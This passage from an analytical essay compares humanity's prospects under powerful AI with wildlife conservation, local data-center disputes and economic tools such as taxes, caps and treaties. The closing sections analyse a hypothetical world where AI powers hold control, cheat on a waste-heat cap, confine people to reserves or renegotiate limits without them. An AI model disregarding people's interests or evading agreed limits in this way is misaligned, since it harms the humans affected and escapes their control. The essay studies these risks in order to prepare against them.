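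Controlling invasive and other harmful species had the largest average effect, about 7 standard deviations. Protected areas had an effect of 1.4 standard deviations, the smallest of the four types of action with enough trials to give a clear result. The result for protected areas matters for the comparison with AI because people would most need an expanding industry to set land aside for them. Langhammer and colleagues found that protected areas often fail for lack of staff and money.

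Well-run reserves can make a large difference. A 2024 Arizona State University study found that deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon was 1.7 to 20 times higher outside protected areas and Indigenous lands than inside them. But governments tend to put reserves where they cost little. In 2009, Joppa and Pfaff found that protected land in most countries was higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than unprotected land.

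The world spends more than $121 billion a year on conservation, or about 0.1 percent of its output, though people spend part of it for their own benefit. That share is about a thousand times larger than the one millionth in Paul Christiano's argument about kindness to weaker creatures. An effective global program would cost $178 billion to $524 billion, at most half a percent of output. Many species are still declining, so slight concern for weaker creatures has not been enough to protect them while they and humans need the same planet.

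### Three recoveries and a failure

Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the 20th century. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell from about 27,000 to 450 by the 1950s, but Zerbini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that they had recovered to about 25,000. The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted in 1982 to stop commercial hunting starting in 1986. Nautilus reports that the total mass of marine mammals began to rebound after that.

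The moratorium only partly explains the humpbacks' recovery, because the Commission had already banned hunting them in the Southern Hemisphere in 1963. Soviet fleets secretly broke the Commission's rules until foreign observers came aboard in 1972. By 1982 vegetable oils had largely replaced whale oil in margarine and soap, and few countries still had whaling fleets. But a substitute doesn't always save a species. Kerosene had replaced whale oil in lamps a century earlier, but whalers with faster ships then found new buyers and killed far more whales than before.

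Mountain gorillas live in two forests in central Africa. In one of them, in the Virunga volcanoes, the population fell to about 250 in 1981 and grew to 604 by 2016. Robbins and colleagues reported in 2011 that gorilla groups accustomed to people, which rangers could guard every day and vets could treat, grew by 4.1 percent a year, while other groups shrank by 0.7 percent a year. Tourism helps pay for this protection. Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with the gorillas and shares a tenth of its park revenue with nearby communities.

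The bald eagle's decline most resembles harm from industry. In 1940 the United States made it illegal to kill the birds, but by 1963 only 417 nesting pairs remained outside Alaska. The law didn't restrict DDT, an insecticide that washed into rivers, built up in fish and thinned the eagles' eggshells until they broke. Farmers sprayed it to kill insects, and the harm to eagles was a side effect. The government banned most uses of DDT in 1972 and later protected the birds and their nesting sites under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. There were nearly 9,800 pairs when the eagle came off the endangered list in 2007, and about 71,000 by 2019.

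Fishers in the Gulf of California kill vaquitas by accident. These small porpoises live only in a 4,000-square-kilometer area of the gulf, and they drown in gillnets set for shrimp and for totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder sells for thousands of dollars in China. Their numbers fell from 567 in 1997 to between 7 and 10 in 2025, according to Scientific American. Mexico banned most gillnets in the area in 2015 and paid fishers for their losses, but it later stopped the payments, and illegal fishing continued.

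The 2025 survey is weak evidence of a small increase in vaquitas, because its estimated range overlaps with the previous year's. Sea Shepherd (2025), a conservation group that runs the survey with the Mexican government, gives a 67 percent probability that observers saw 7 to 10 animals, compared with a 75 percent probability of 6 to 8 the year before. The survey does show that the vaquita population has not repeated its earlier fall of 45 percent in a single year.

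Four cases chosen for their outcomes can't prove what makes protection work, but the differences between them are suggestive.

| Condition | Whales | Mountain gorillas | Bald eagles | Vaquitas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who care and have power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mostly far from the fishing towns |
| Low cost or a substitute | Vegetable oils | None for the land | Other insecticides | Other fishing gear, which often catches less |
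| Clear legal protection | Yes | Yes | Against DDT only from 1972 | Yes, from 2015 |
| Enforcement | Weak until 1972 | Daily patrols | Fairly easy, since few companies made DDT | Weak |
| Income for those who bear the cost | Few whalers were left by 1982 | Tourism | Farmers lost little | Payments that stopped |
| Action before numbers collapsed | Late, with hundreds left | Late, with about 250 left | Late, with hundreds of pairs left | Very late, with fewer than 100 left |

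### If people were the ones who needed protection

If AI systems held the power, protecting people would require some of those systems to care about people or remain under human control. Those systems would also need a way to bind the rest. The whaling moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, but the treaty let any country opt out by objecting, and Norway objected and still hunts whales. A similar opt-out for AI systems would protect people only from those that already wanted to spare them. Care can also be selective. Humans work harder to save gorillas than beetles, and an AI might value some people and not others.

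Humans had substitutes when the harm came from one product, such as whale oil or DDT. Industry could similarly filter its smoke or desalinate seawater at a modest cost. But land is harder to replace. By the earlier estimate, leaving people half of the land could halve industry's power once solar panels had filled the rest. Humans have seldom given up that much for wildlife. The two forests where mountain gorillas live, for example, cover less than 800 square kilometers.

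Legal protection for people would have to limit the activity that harms them. A law against killing people would do nothing about waste heat, polluted rivers or the price of farmland, just as the 1940 law against killing bald eagles did nothing about DDT.

People could not enforce protections against machines much more powerful than themselves, so AI systems would have to police one another or the protections would have to be physical. The Mexican navy has sunk concrete blocks with hooks in the area where vaquitas are most common, and the hooks snag gillnets even when no patrol boat is near. But physical barriers protect only the places where they are installed. Sea Shepherd's *Report of the Campaign for Visual Observer Training and Photographing of Vaquita* (2026) records three sightings that May, all outside the main protected zone and two of them in waters without blocks.

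An AI-run company that left a valley to its farmers would lose income and have a reason to cheat. Other AI powers could compensate it, or people could if they still owned enough. The vaquita shows what can happen when people who lose income to protect a species get too little in return. The IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *Vaquita in the spotlight* (2026) reports that the vaquita's recovery committee, CIRVA, stressed that saving it depends on enforcement, removing gillnets and switching to other gear. CIRVA (2026) also wants a trusted resident of one of the fishing towns to speak with the authorities. An AI power asked to give up land might similarly cooperate more if it had helped write the rules.

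Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* drew wide attention to the dangers of DDT in 1962, and the United States banned it ten years later. A harmful industry that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in that time. Conservationists usually began after a species had become rare, but humanity has the advantage that it still has 8 billion members and controls the governments that could act.

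### What people can do that animals cannot

In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes the view that a superintelligence would have no more reason to trade with humans than humans have to trade with ants. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning narrow gaps, mending cracks and chasing other insects off crops. They could also leave a kitchen to save its owner the trouble of killing them. Grace thinks people don't trade with ants mainly because they cannot tell ants what they want, whereas people and AI systems can already talk to each other.

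Language would make some peaceful bargains possible. A town could agree to stay away from a solar field in return for water, but no one can make a similar deal with a deer that eats maize. Still, people who can negotiate may have nothing valuable to offer, and they could lose their homes by agreeing to leave without a fight. Grace's essay therefore gives a good reason to doubt the comparison with ants, and a weaker reason to expect that people could earn a living from trade with machines.

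People also own land and companies, though ownership would help only while those in power respected it. A larger advantage is that people are building the AI systems that may later have power over them. Gorillas had no influence on human values, but developers can train AI systems to care about people and test whether the training worked. How much this helps depends on how reliable the training is.

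Humans are also harder to wipe out by accident than most endangered species. Vaquitas are confined to the Gulf of California, but people live on every continent except Antarctica and can heat, cool and irrigate the places they move to, so losing one region would not end humanity. These advantages protect people less if industry expands everywhere at once.

### Protectors who need the same planet

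The comparison with wildlife is too hopeful in one respect, because humans who protect nature also depend on it for air, water and food. More than half of the world's economic output, about $44 trillion a year, depends moderately or highly on nature, according to Arizona State University. DDT built up in human bodies as well as in fish, so people had their own reasons to ban it. Machines that need neither food nor oxygen would lack most of these motives.

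Self-interest does less to protect individual species than to protect rivers, forests and fisheries. Few Americans depended on eagles, and most people who opposed whaling had never bought whale meat. People protected these animals mainly because they liked them or thought it wrong to destroy them, and an AI could in principle care about people in the same way. But rivers, forests and fisheries are closer to what people would need an AI to preserve, and an AI that was fond of humans might still neglect the soil and water that keep them alive.

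### Whether survival in reserves would be a success

Conservationists usually count a species as saved when enough animals survive to breed. Wild tigers increased from about 3,200 in 2010 to 5,700 in 2025, which ZSL calls one of the clearest examples of success. But there may have been 100,000 tigers in 1900. If humanity shrank by the same proportion, fewer than 500 million people would be left, and a biologist might still consider the species safe.

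Conservation also puts populations ahead of individuals. The most effective type of action in Langhammer and colleagues' analysis often involves killing some animals to help others. In 2017 a team tried to save vaquitas by moving them into captivity, and gave up after a captured female died. An AI that aimed to preserve humanity as a species might accept similar losses among people.

Reserves have already displaced people. In 1991, Uganda made Bwindi, a forest where gorillas live, a national park and evicted the Batwa, who had hunted and gathered food there for generations. They received little compensation, and many ended up as landless farm laborers. The officials who planned the park wanted to save gorillas, and they could evict the Batwa without wishing them harm.

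If an AI confined people to a reserve, they could likewise survive and still lose their homes, their work and their say in how they live. Unlike gorillas, people need a say in how their reserve is run. A reserve for humans would come closer to success if it had enough land and water to feed everyone, and if its residents could leave and could change its rules.

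## What local conflicts over data centers show

People who live beside data centers, unlike wild animals, can vote, sue and object to permits. They have done all three many times since 2023, and the results give some evidence about whether today's institutions can restrain AI's physical growth. So far, they have more often changed how companies build than stopped construction.

### Air: gas turbines at the Tennessee border

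Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The grid could not supply them with power as fast as xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers.

The evidence of pollution from Colossus 1 is mixed. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) reports a satellite analysis of nitrogen dioxide, a lung irritant, that University of Tennessee researchers did for TIME. Average levels were only 3 percent higher after June 2024 than before, but peak levels rose by 79 percent beside the data center and 9 percent in nearby Boxtown. Satellites showed no significant change in fine particles.

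Colossus 2 is much larger and has a clearer effect. Its turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that there were 69 of them by July 2026, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, compared satellite readings from April to July 2026 with readings at the same hours and dates in the two previous years. After subtracting changes in the surrounding area, they found that nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers of the turbines had risen by about half. No other rise among 656 US urban locations since 2020 was as unusual. The increase grew as more turbines arrived, and it extended downwind. Two older power plants nearby would have had to emit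 about 75 times as much as they did to explain it.

About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, three-quarters are Black, and more than a quarter live below the poverty line. The satellites measure the gas in a whole column of air, so they do not show exactly what people breathe, and the nearest recently active official monitor is 25 kilometers away. Local measurements have not resolved this uncertainty, and *Shelby Co. Health Department Questions Integrity of Community Air Monitoring Report Data* (Stephenson, 2026) describes a dispute between county officials and researchers over a community study of South Memphis.

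The harm to health is an estimate from models. Qiang and colleagues calculate that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, starting from an inventory that puts their emissions at 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated the emissions from satellite data instead and got 870 kilograms an hour. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, that would mean

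4.4 × 870 ÷ 216 ≈ 18 deaths a year

Gas deliveries to the site support the lower emissions figure, but the fourfold gap shows how uncertain the number of deaths is. Power from the regional grid also causes deaths, partly because some of it comes from coal. Qiang and colleagues counted sulfur dioxide and soot as well as nitrogen oxides, and estimated that the turbines did about as much damage per megawatt-hour as the grid. The company's choice of turbines may therefore have changed who breathed the pollution more than how many people died.

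Selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a control that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, would prevent about 88 percent of the estimated deaths. Only 14 of the 69 turbines have it. The table shows why a regulator might not require SCR even on new turbines, depending on which benefits the regulator counts.

| Benefits counted | Health benefit per dollar spent on SCR |
|---|---|
| All states, one year | $0.18 |
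| All states, two years | $0.33 to $0.34 |
| All states, 30 years | $1.49 to $1.62 |
| Mississippi only, 30 years | $0.27 to $0.29 |

A turbine can work for 30 years at a series of sites, but Mississippi regulators let each one stay without an air permit for less than 12 months. Only 18 percent of the estimated deaths are in Mississippi. The state border and the short stay leave most of the damage out of what regulators count, as the company accounts did in the earlier smelter example. Qiang and colleagues propose emission standards that follow a turbine from site to site.

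The civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi in April 2026. In June, the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused on October 19. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines are not exempt from air permits as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

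That ruling did not shut the turbines down. Under an agreement with state regulators, most of those without SCR can stay until between March and July 2027, nearly two years after the first units arrived. The units with SCR must be removed by the end of 2026.

In November the state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). All of them must have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), and Gauld and colleagues calculate that the permit allows about a nineteenth of the emissions they measured. The NAACP's lawyers still expect harm, and SELC's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) projects tens of millions of dollars in health damage a year, but nobody can measure the damage until the plant runs.

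Fines may not be large enough to change such decisions. The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 69 turbines as one violation, the total would be $8.6 million a day. Gaffney cites an industry estimate that AI data centers bring in at least $10 million a year per megawatt, or $27 million a day for a site the size of Colossus 2. The estimate is for revenue, not profit, and xAI may earn less, but the comparison shows why a company might prefer to build first and deal with legal challenges later. The company could separately face $6.1 million in fines over alleged violations of its water permit, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026).

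People near the turbines have mostly stayed. Gaffney interviewed Taylor Logsdon, whose children say the noise keeps them awake despite a $7 million sound wall. The family pays about $500 a month on its mortgage, and Logsdon doesn't think they could afford to move. The family hasn't been displaced, but its situation shows that people with little money may stay in a place after it becomes worse to live in.

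### Water: a redesign in Uruguay

Google planned a data center in Canelones, near Uruguay's capital, Montevideo, that would use 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day for cooling, about as much as 55,000 people use at home. The public learned the figure in 2023, after the researcher Daniel Pena sued the environment ministry for it. By then the country's worst drought in over 70 years had nearly emptied Montevideo's main reservoir, and the state water company was adding salty estuary water to the supply.

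The data center did not cause the shortage, because Google had not built it yet. It would have raised greater Montevideo's water use of about 550 million liters a day by 1.4 percent. The water company was losing about half the water it treated, mainly through leaks, so fixing a small part of its pipes could have saved more than Google planned to use. But even a small new demand can matter in a drought, and residents had reason to object to a private company getting fresh water while theirs was salty.

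Google switched to air cooling and cut the project to about a third of its original size. The government approved the new plan, and construction began in August 2024. The new plan kept the project in Canelones and eliminated most of the water use, though air cooling usually takes more electricity.

In a similar dispute in Tucson, Arizona, the city council unanimously refused in August 2025 to annex the site of Project Blue, a planned data center campus that needed city water. The developer kept the site, which lies outside the city, but responded by switching to a cooling system that uses much less water.

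Many data centers use less water than these plans would have required. JLARC, the research commission of Virginia's legislature, found in 2024 that 83 percent of the state's data centers used no more water than a large office building. A few large sites can still strain a dry town's water supply, so a national average is little help in judging any one dispute.

### Land: Prince William County

In Prince William County, Virginia, developers wanted to build up to 37 data centers on about 850 hectares beside a Civil War battlefield. The Digital Gateway project would have replaced houses, fields and woods in an area where the county had limited building for decades. If all that land grew wheat at the yield in the earlier rent example, it could supply grain for about 22,000 people. No one today would go hungry without that grain, so the dispute was mainly about homes, scenery and noise.

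Many of the landowners wanted to sell because developers offered some of them close to $1 million an acre. Neighbors who were staying had no such offer. The sales are a small example of how voluntary deals can change a place for people who never agreed to them.

In a June 2023 primary, voters rejected the county board's chair, who supported the project. The outgoing board approved the project anyway that December, by four votes to three, after a 27-hour meeting. In August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. The developers appealed.

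The residents won in that court because of a mistake in the newspaper notices, which a county can correct before voting again. Changing the general rules could protect more land. Urbano (2026) reports in *Data Centers* that the county moved in September 2026 to end "by-right" development, which lets a company build in certain zones without a public hearing on each project.

### Power: household bills in the PJM grid

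The PJM electricity market serves 67 million people. Besides buying electricity, it pays power plants to commit to being available when demand is highest. An auction sets a single price for every plant that wins. If data centers raise demand faster than companies can build plants, that price rises for everyone, including households far from any data center.

PJM's independent market monitor compared the actual results of three auctions with what they would have been without data centers.

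| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost (billions) | Part due to data centers (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $29 | $2.2 | Not in the comparison |
| 2025–26 | $270 | $14.7 | $9.3 |
| 2026–27 | $329 | $16.1 | $7.3 |
| 2027–28 | $333 | $16.4 | $6.5 |

A household that accounts for 2 kilowatts of peak demand would have paid this much more in 2025–26 than the year before:

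2 × (270 − 29) ÷ 1,000 × 365 ≈ $176

That is about $15 a month. The monitor's comparison implies that data centers account for roughly $10 a month of the household's cost in 2025–26. This slightly overstates their effect on households, since data centers pay some of the $9.3 billion themselves. The monitor's figures also depend on demand forecasts, and some of the data centers in them may never open.

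The result does not contradict Kauf's finding that growing demand need not raise prices, because PJM had little spare capacity.

State governors won a cap on auction prices, which took effect in 2026–27. In January 2026 the governors and the White House also urged PJM to make technology companies finance new power plants through long contracts. A cap protects households for a while but does not add to the electricity supply.

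Ohio regulators tried a more direct remedy in 2025, requiring new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. Requests for power then fell from 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Developers may have taken some projects elsewhere, but others were probably speculative, because reserving power had cost little.

In about 2022, the Irish grid operator, EirGrid, stopped approving most new data center connections around Dublin, but growth continued because companies with existing contracts kept adding servers. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024. New rules in December 2025 allowed new connections again for data centers that provide their own generation or storage.

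### How much the moratoriums have stopped

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first US state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centers. The governor's order halts permits for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year, while officials write new rules, according to *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that when the moratorium began, large projects in the state, including data centers, were seeking more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections.

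New York's order has not ended the dispute over data centers there. In *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, Dalban (2026) reported in early December that a bill with stringent rules for data centers was on its way to the governor. Oregon's governor has asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes as a moratorium in practice.

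Local governments have been more willing to act. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Most of these measures are temporary and give officials time to write standards. The pauses vary widely in length. Lochbuie, a small Colorado town, adopted a five-year pause, while Memphis chose a short one over a proposed one-year pause (BDCnetwork, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026). Woodford County became the first in Kentucky to adopt a permanent ban.

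Counts of how local opposition affects data center projects differ because the groups compiling them measure different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. That total includes many forms of opposition and is based on the announced value of projects, some of which might have failed anyway.

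SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data center industries, checked individual projects in areas with moratoriums. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives its results from October 2026:

- More than 300 local moratoriums covered areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers.
- Only three projects, with 2.3 gigawatts between them, were likely to face delays.
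- The firm expected 38 gigawatts of data centers to open in 2027.

The delayed capacity equals about three weeks of construction at the 2027 pace. Most moratoriums did not cover the data center's site, or did not cover the permits it needed when it needed them. One reason may be that many governments now adopt moratoriums before any company has applied, as Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* describes.

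The SemiAnalysis count leaves out a pause on permits in Texas and can't show how many developers avoided a county because of its rules. Aton notes that local rules that vary from place to place also add time and expense. Still, by this count, local moratoriums appear to have slowed total construction very little so far.

### What companies offer in return

Supporters of data centers point first to tax revenue. Loudoun County, next to Prince William, estimates that data centers pay $26 in taxes for every dollar of county services they use. That money helps pay for schools and keeps other taxes lower. People in Tennessee who breathe exhaust from Mississippi don't benefit in this way from Mississippi's taxes.

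Data centers support fewer jobs once construction ends. JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia, but most come from building new sites. A typical finished data center employs about 50 people full time, so a county that depends on construction work has a reason to keep approving buildings.

Companies also say their equipment is becoming more efficient and that they will cover their own power costs. In January 2026, for example, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough that households don't cover the cost of serving its data centers. The industry's total electricity use has risen despite greater efficiency, but companies covering their own power costs could fix much of the problem with household bills.

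It could also worsen air pollution. By mid-2026, companies had planned 189 gigawatts of gas power for US data centers, nearly twice as much as six months earlier, and nearly half of the proposed equipment would pollute more than the most efficient gas plants. *Noise pollution from data centers is coming* (Eggers, 2026) reports that developers plan dozens of projects like xAI's in states friendly to industry. A rule that protects one resource can therefore harm another unless officials consider electricity, water and air together.

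### Votes, courts and permits

These disputes support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can still govern the growth of AI infrastructure. A researcher's lawsuit revealed Google's planned water use in Uruguay, a judge in Virginia voided a large rezoning, and in most US states at least one city or county has moved to pause data center construction. None of the data centers in these cases is controlled by an AI that could ignore a court.

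Residents near data centers succeeded where they had votes, courts and permit powers, so their victories are no evidence that people without these powers would be safe in the distant future. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people have lost most of their political power before machine industry takes the farmland. In Soares's scenario, an AI has already defeated any government that might restrain it.

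The Southaven case also shows that these protections can weaken while people still have them. Most people in the affected area could not vote in Mississippi. The federal government supported the company partly because it considered the company's AI important for national security, and the Pentagon was a customer. If countries came to depend more on AI to compete with one another, their governments might have stronger reasons to side with industry against nearby residents.

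The ruling also came late. The turbines' capacity more than doubled between March and May 2026, and Qiang and colleagues found that satellite data could have revealed the pollution by May, but the judge did not rule on the turbines' exemption until the end of October.

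## Which limits on industrial harm could hold among many AI powers

The Mississippi ruling came five months after the satellite data. An industry that doubled every year would grow by a third in that time, so a limit on it would have to work quickly. AI powers would also have no court above them, so the limit would have to depend on what they could do to one another.

### Six tools and how they fail

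In the earlier smelter example, the owner earns $10 million a year while the smoke costs a neighboring company $4 million and villagers $30 million. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that governments should tax such activities according to the harm they do to others. A $34 million tax would lead the owner to clean the smoke or close the smelter, whichever cost less, and officials would not need to know which option that was.

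But a rich enough industry could pay the tax and carry on. The tax also has to keep up with demand. Suppose that doubling the price of energy, tax included, halves the amount industry buys. If demand at any given price doubles every year, the price has to double every year just to keep energy use constant. If legislators changed the tax only every three years, energy use could grow eightfold between changes.

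Ronald Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) considers bargaining instead. If the villagers had a legal right to clean air, the owner would have to pay them at least $30 million, so the smelter would close. If the owner had a right to pollute, the villagers could pay slightly more than the $6 million the owner keeps after compensating the company next door, and the smelter would also close, but at the villagers' expense.

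Coase stressed that real bargaining is often too costly to work this way. Eight billion people would struggle to bargain over Earth's temperature, because each would hope the others would pay. Growth would also raise the price. If the smelter's profits doubled every year, after ten years villagers without a right to clean air would have to offer about $6 billion.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, and nobody would be left to sue over a disaster that killed everyone. A company worth $1 billion that does $30 billion of damage can lose only the $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. If the lawsuit took four years, an industry that doubled every year would be 16 times larger by the time it was decided.

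A land reserve is easier to police because satellites can detect a solar field on protected farmland. But it doesn't keep out heat or smoke from outside, and the temptation to break it grows with the value of the land. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and the government took the land in 1877. At the rent of $250,000 per hectare in the earlier wheat example, all the world's cropland would bring in about $400 trillion a year, more than three times the world's current economic output.

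A fixed cap limits total harm, however much companies would pay to do more. But the cap may be set too high, and powers may cheat or press to raise it. A limit on the growth rate gives people more time but doesn't limit how large industry eventually becomes. At 5 percent a year, industry would take 66 years to become 25 times larger, compared with under five years if it doubled annually. Cheating would also bring slow gains, since a power that grew by 7 percent a year while its rivals kept to 5 would be about 20 percent larger than them after ten years.

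### Why steep harm favors a cap

Martin Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974) compares a tax with a cap when officials do not know how much companies would gain from more of a harmful activity. A tax fixes the price, so any mistake changes the amount of harm. A cap fixes the amount, so a mistake changes what companies give up. For industrial energy use, Weitzman's result becomes

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (c − d) ÷ (2c²)

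Here σ is the typical error in officials' estimate of what one more terawatt is worth to industry. Each terawatt already in use lowers the value of an extra one by c and raises the harm from it by d. The cap is better if d is larger than c.

Suppose σ is $10 billion a year and c is $0.1 billion. Under a tax, a typical error would change energy use by 100 terawatts. The tax would still be better than the cap by an average of $450 billion a year if d were $0.01 billion, but the cap would be better by $4.5 trillion if d were $1 billion.

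The harm from warming rises steeply, since people can tolerate a few degrees much better than 6 or 12. Yearly doubling adds to the uncertainty, because officials who misjudged the growth by one year would be wrong about industry's size by a factor of two.

Many economists prefer a tax to a cap for carbon dioxide because one year's emissions add little to what has built up in the air, so the harm rises slowly with each extra tonne. Waste heat doesn't build up over centuries in the same way, and Earth would start to warm within a few years of a rise in heat output. The formula for choosing between a tax and a cap assumes that harm and value change along straight lines, which describes a threshold poorly. It also assumes that officials can enforce both equally well.

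### A cap of one watt per square meter

Suppose AI powers agreed to limit industry's waste heat to an average of 1 watt per square meter of Earth's surface. Because the surface is about 510 trillion square meters, the cap would allow 510 terawatts, some 25 times present energy use:

log₂(510 ÷ 20) ≈ 4.7 doublings

If energy use doubled every year, industry would reach the cap in under five years. At the cap, its waste heat would warm Earth by about 0.3 °C according to the simple equation, or 0.9 °C with the central estimate of climate feedbacks, in addition to warming from greenhouse gases. Fewer than three more doublings would produce the 7 watts per square meter that could warm Earth by 6 °C.

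The cap should limit added heat rather than energy use, because some sources add less heat than others. Balbi and Lingam note that wind, water and tidal power may add no heat directly. By the earlier estimate, solar panels on cropland add half a watt of heat per watt of electricity, so the cap would allow about 1,020 terawatts from them. At 40 watts per square meter, those panels would need some 25 million square kilometers, more than all the cropland in the world. A heat cap would therefore also need a land reserve.

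The powers would also have to divide the 510 terawatts. If shares depended on each power's size when the cap began, every power would have a reason to expand beforehand. To avoid this, they could base shares on size at an earlier date, or auction permits and give people the money. If people kept 80 terawatts, or 10 kilowatts each, which is slightly more than the average American uses now, five equal powers could have 86 terawatts each.

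The table shows what happens if one power cheats and doubles its industry every year while the other four obey.

| Time since cheating began | Cheater (terawatts) | Other four powers together (terawatts) | Cheater's share of the five powers' industry | Total heat (watts per square meter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 86 | 344 | 20 percent | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 102 | 344 | 23 percent | 1.03 |
| 1 year | 172 | 344 | 33 percent | 1.17 |
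| 2 years | 344 | 344 | 50 percent | 1.51 |

After one year the cheater is twice the size of each of its four rivals, but still half the size of all four combined. After two years it is as large as all four combined, so they would have perhaps a year to find the violation and act on it together.

Measurements of the whole planet would probably be too slow. Satellites already compare the sunlight that reaches Earth with the light and heat that leave it, but changes in clouds and weather can shift that balance by several tenths of a watt per square meter from year to year. That variation would make the cheater's extra 0.17 watts hard to detect.

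Individual sites would be much easier to find. An extra 86 terawatts is about as much heat as 29,000 large nuclear plants release. Infrared cameras on satellites can already detect the warm water that power plants release into lakes and rivers, and repeated images would show new hot spots and whose territory they were in. Clouds block infrared, and a cheater could hide some of the heat by releasing it into deep seawater. Inspectors on the ground and records of fuel and turbine shipments would help detect what the satellites miss.

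### What three treaties suggest

Governments have agreed on limits to harmful or competitive expansion before. Three treaties lasted partly because obeying them required little sacrifice when governments signed.

| Treaty | What countries agreed | Why it was cheap to obey | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | To cut production of chemicals that destroy ozone, later to nearly zero | A few companies made most of them, substitutes soon appeared, and a fund helped poorer countries switch | Some substitutes warm the climate, and countries agreed to cut those only in 2016 |
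| Antarctic Treaty (1959), with a mining ban added in 1991 | No military bases, no new territorial claims and no mining | Nobody was earning money from Antarctica's minerals | Who owns the land, and whether the mining ban will survive a review that members can request from 2048 |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | No nuclear weapons in orbit and no national claims to the Moon or planets | No country could yet make use of them | Whether companies own what they mine, and who may block sunlight |

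The Montreal Protocol has two features that a heat cap could copy. Members may not trade the restricted chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out brings less profit. They can also tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all members, without waiting for each country to ratify the change.

The Montreal Protocol's monitoring would be too slow for an industry that doubles every year. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical once common in insulating foam, began to rise again after 2012. Scientists reported the increase in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China in 2019. The emissions then fell, so the treaty worked, but a cheater's industry could have grown 64-fold in the six years before the increase was reported.

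The Antarctic Treaty has a better system of inspection than the Outer Space Treaty, because each of the countries that run it can send observers to any station at any time. The Outer Space Treaty also lets a country leave with one year's notice, which is long enough for industry to double once.

A heat cap would be easiest to agree on now, while the world uses less than a twentieth of what the cap would allow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements, such as those to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before AI speeds up technological change. In its thought experiment, where the last century's events happen ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. The drawback of agreeing early is that nobody can know whether countries will respect a limit until it prevents them from doing something they want.

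### Enforcement after humans lose power

If AI systems held the power, people would depend on them to inspect one another's power plants and to cut off trade with cheaters.

The powers would have some reason to keep a rule they had inherited. Writing a new one could start a dispute over everyone's share, and a power that broke the old one might lose the others' trust. They might also prefer to leave people's land alone so that no rival could have it. In 1839 five European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, partly because none wanted another to control it. This held for 75 years, until Germany invaded in 1914 to reach France quickly. An AI power could also break a rule protecting people's land to save time.

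But a higher limit could keep the peace just as well. Suppose all five powers agreed to raise the cap from 1 to 20 watts per square meter. Each could have at least 20 times as much industry, and none would fall behind the others. Earth would warm by at least 6 °C by the simple equation, and probably by much more. Stability gives the powers a reason to have some cap, but the level that people need will affect their choice only if at least one power insists on it.

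The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 is a precedent for renegotiating without the people affected. Fourteen states agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, partly to avoid fighting one another, and no African government took part.

Enforcement could fail to protect people even without a new agreement. If one power cheated, its rivals could protect themselves by expanding too. If all five powers doubled their industry in a year, the balance between them would not change, but the total heat would rise to 1.8 watts per square meter. The powers would meet Elinor Ostrom's condition that users monitor one another, but they would be monitoring their rivals' strength rather than Earth's temperature.

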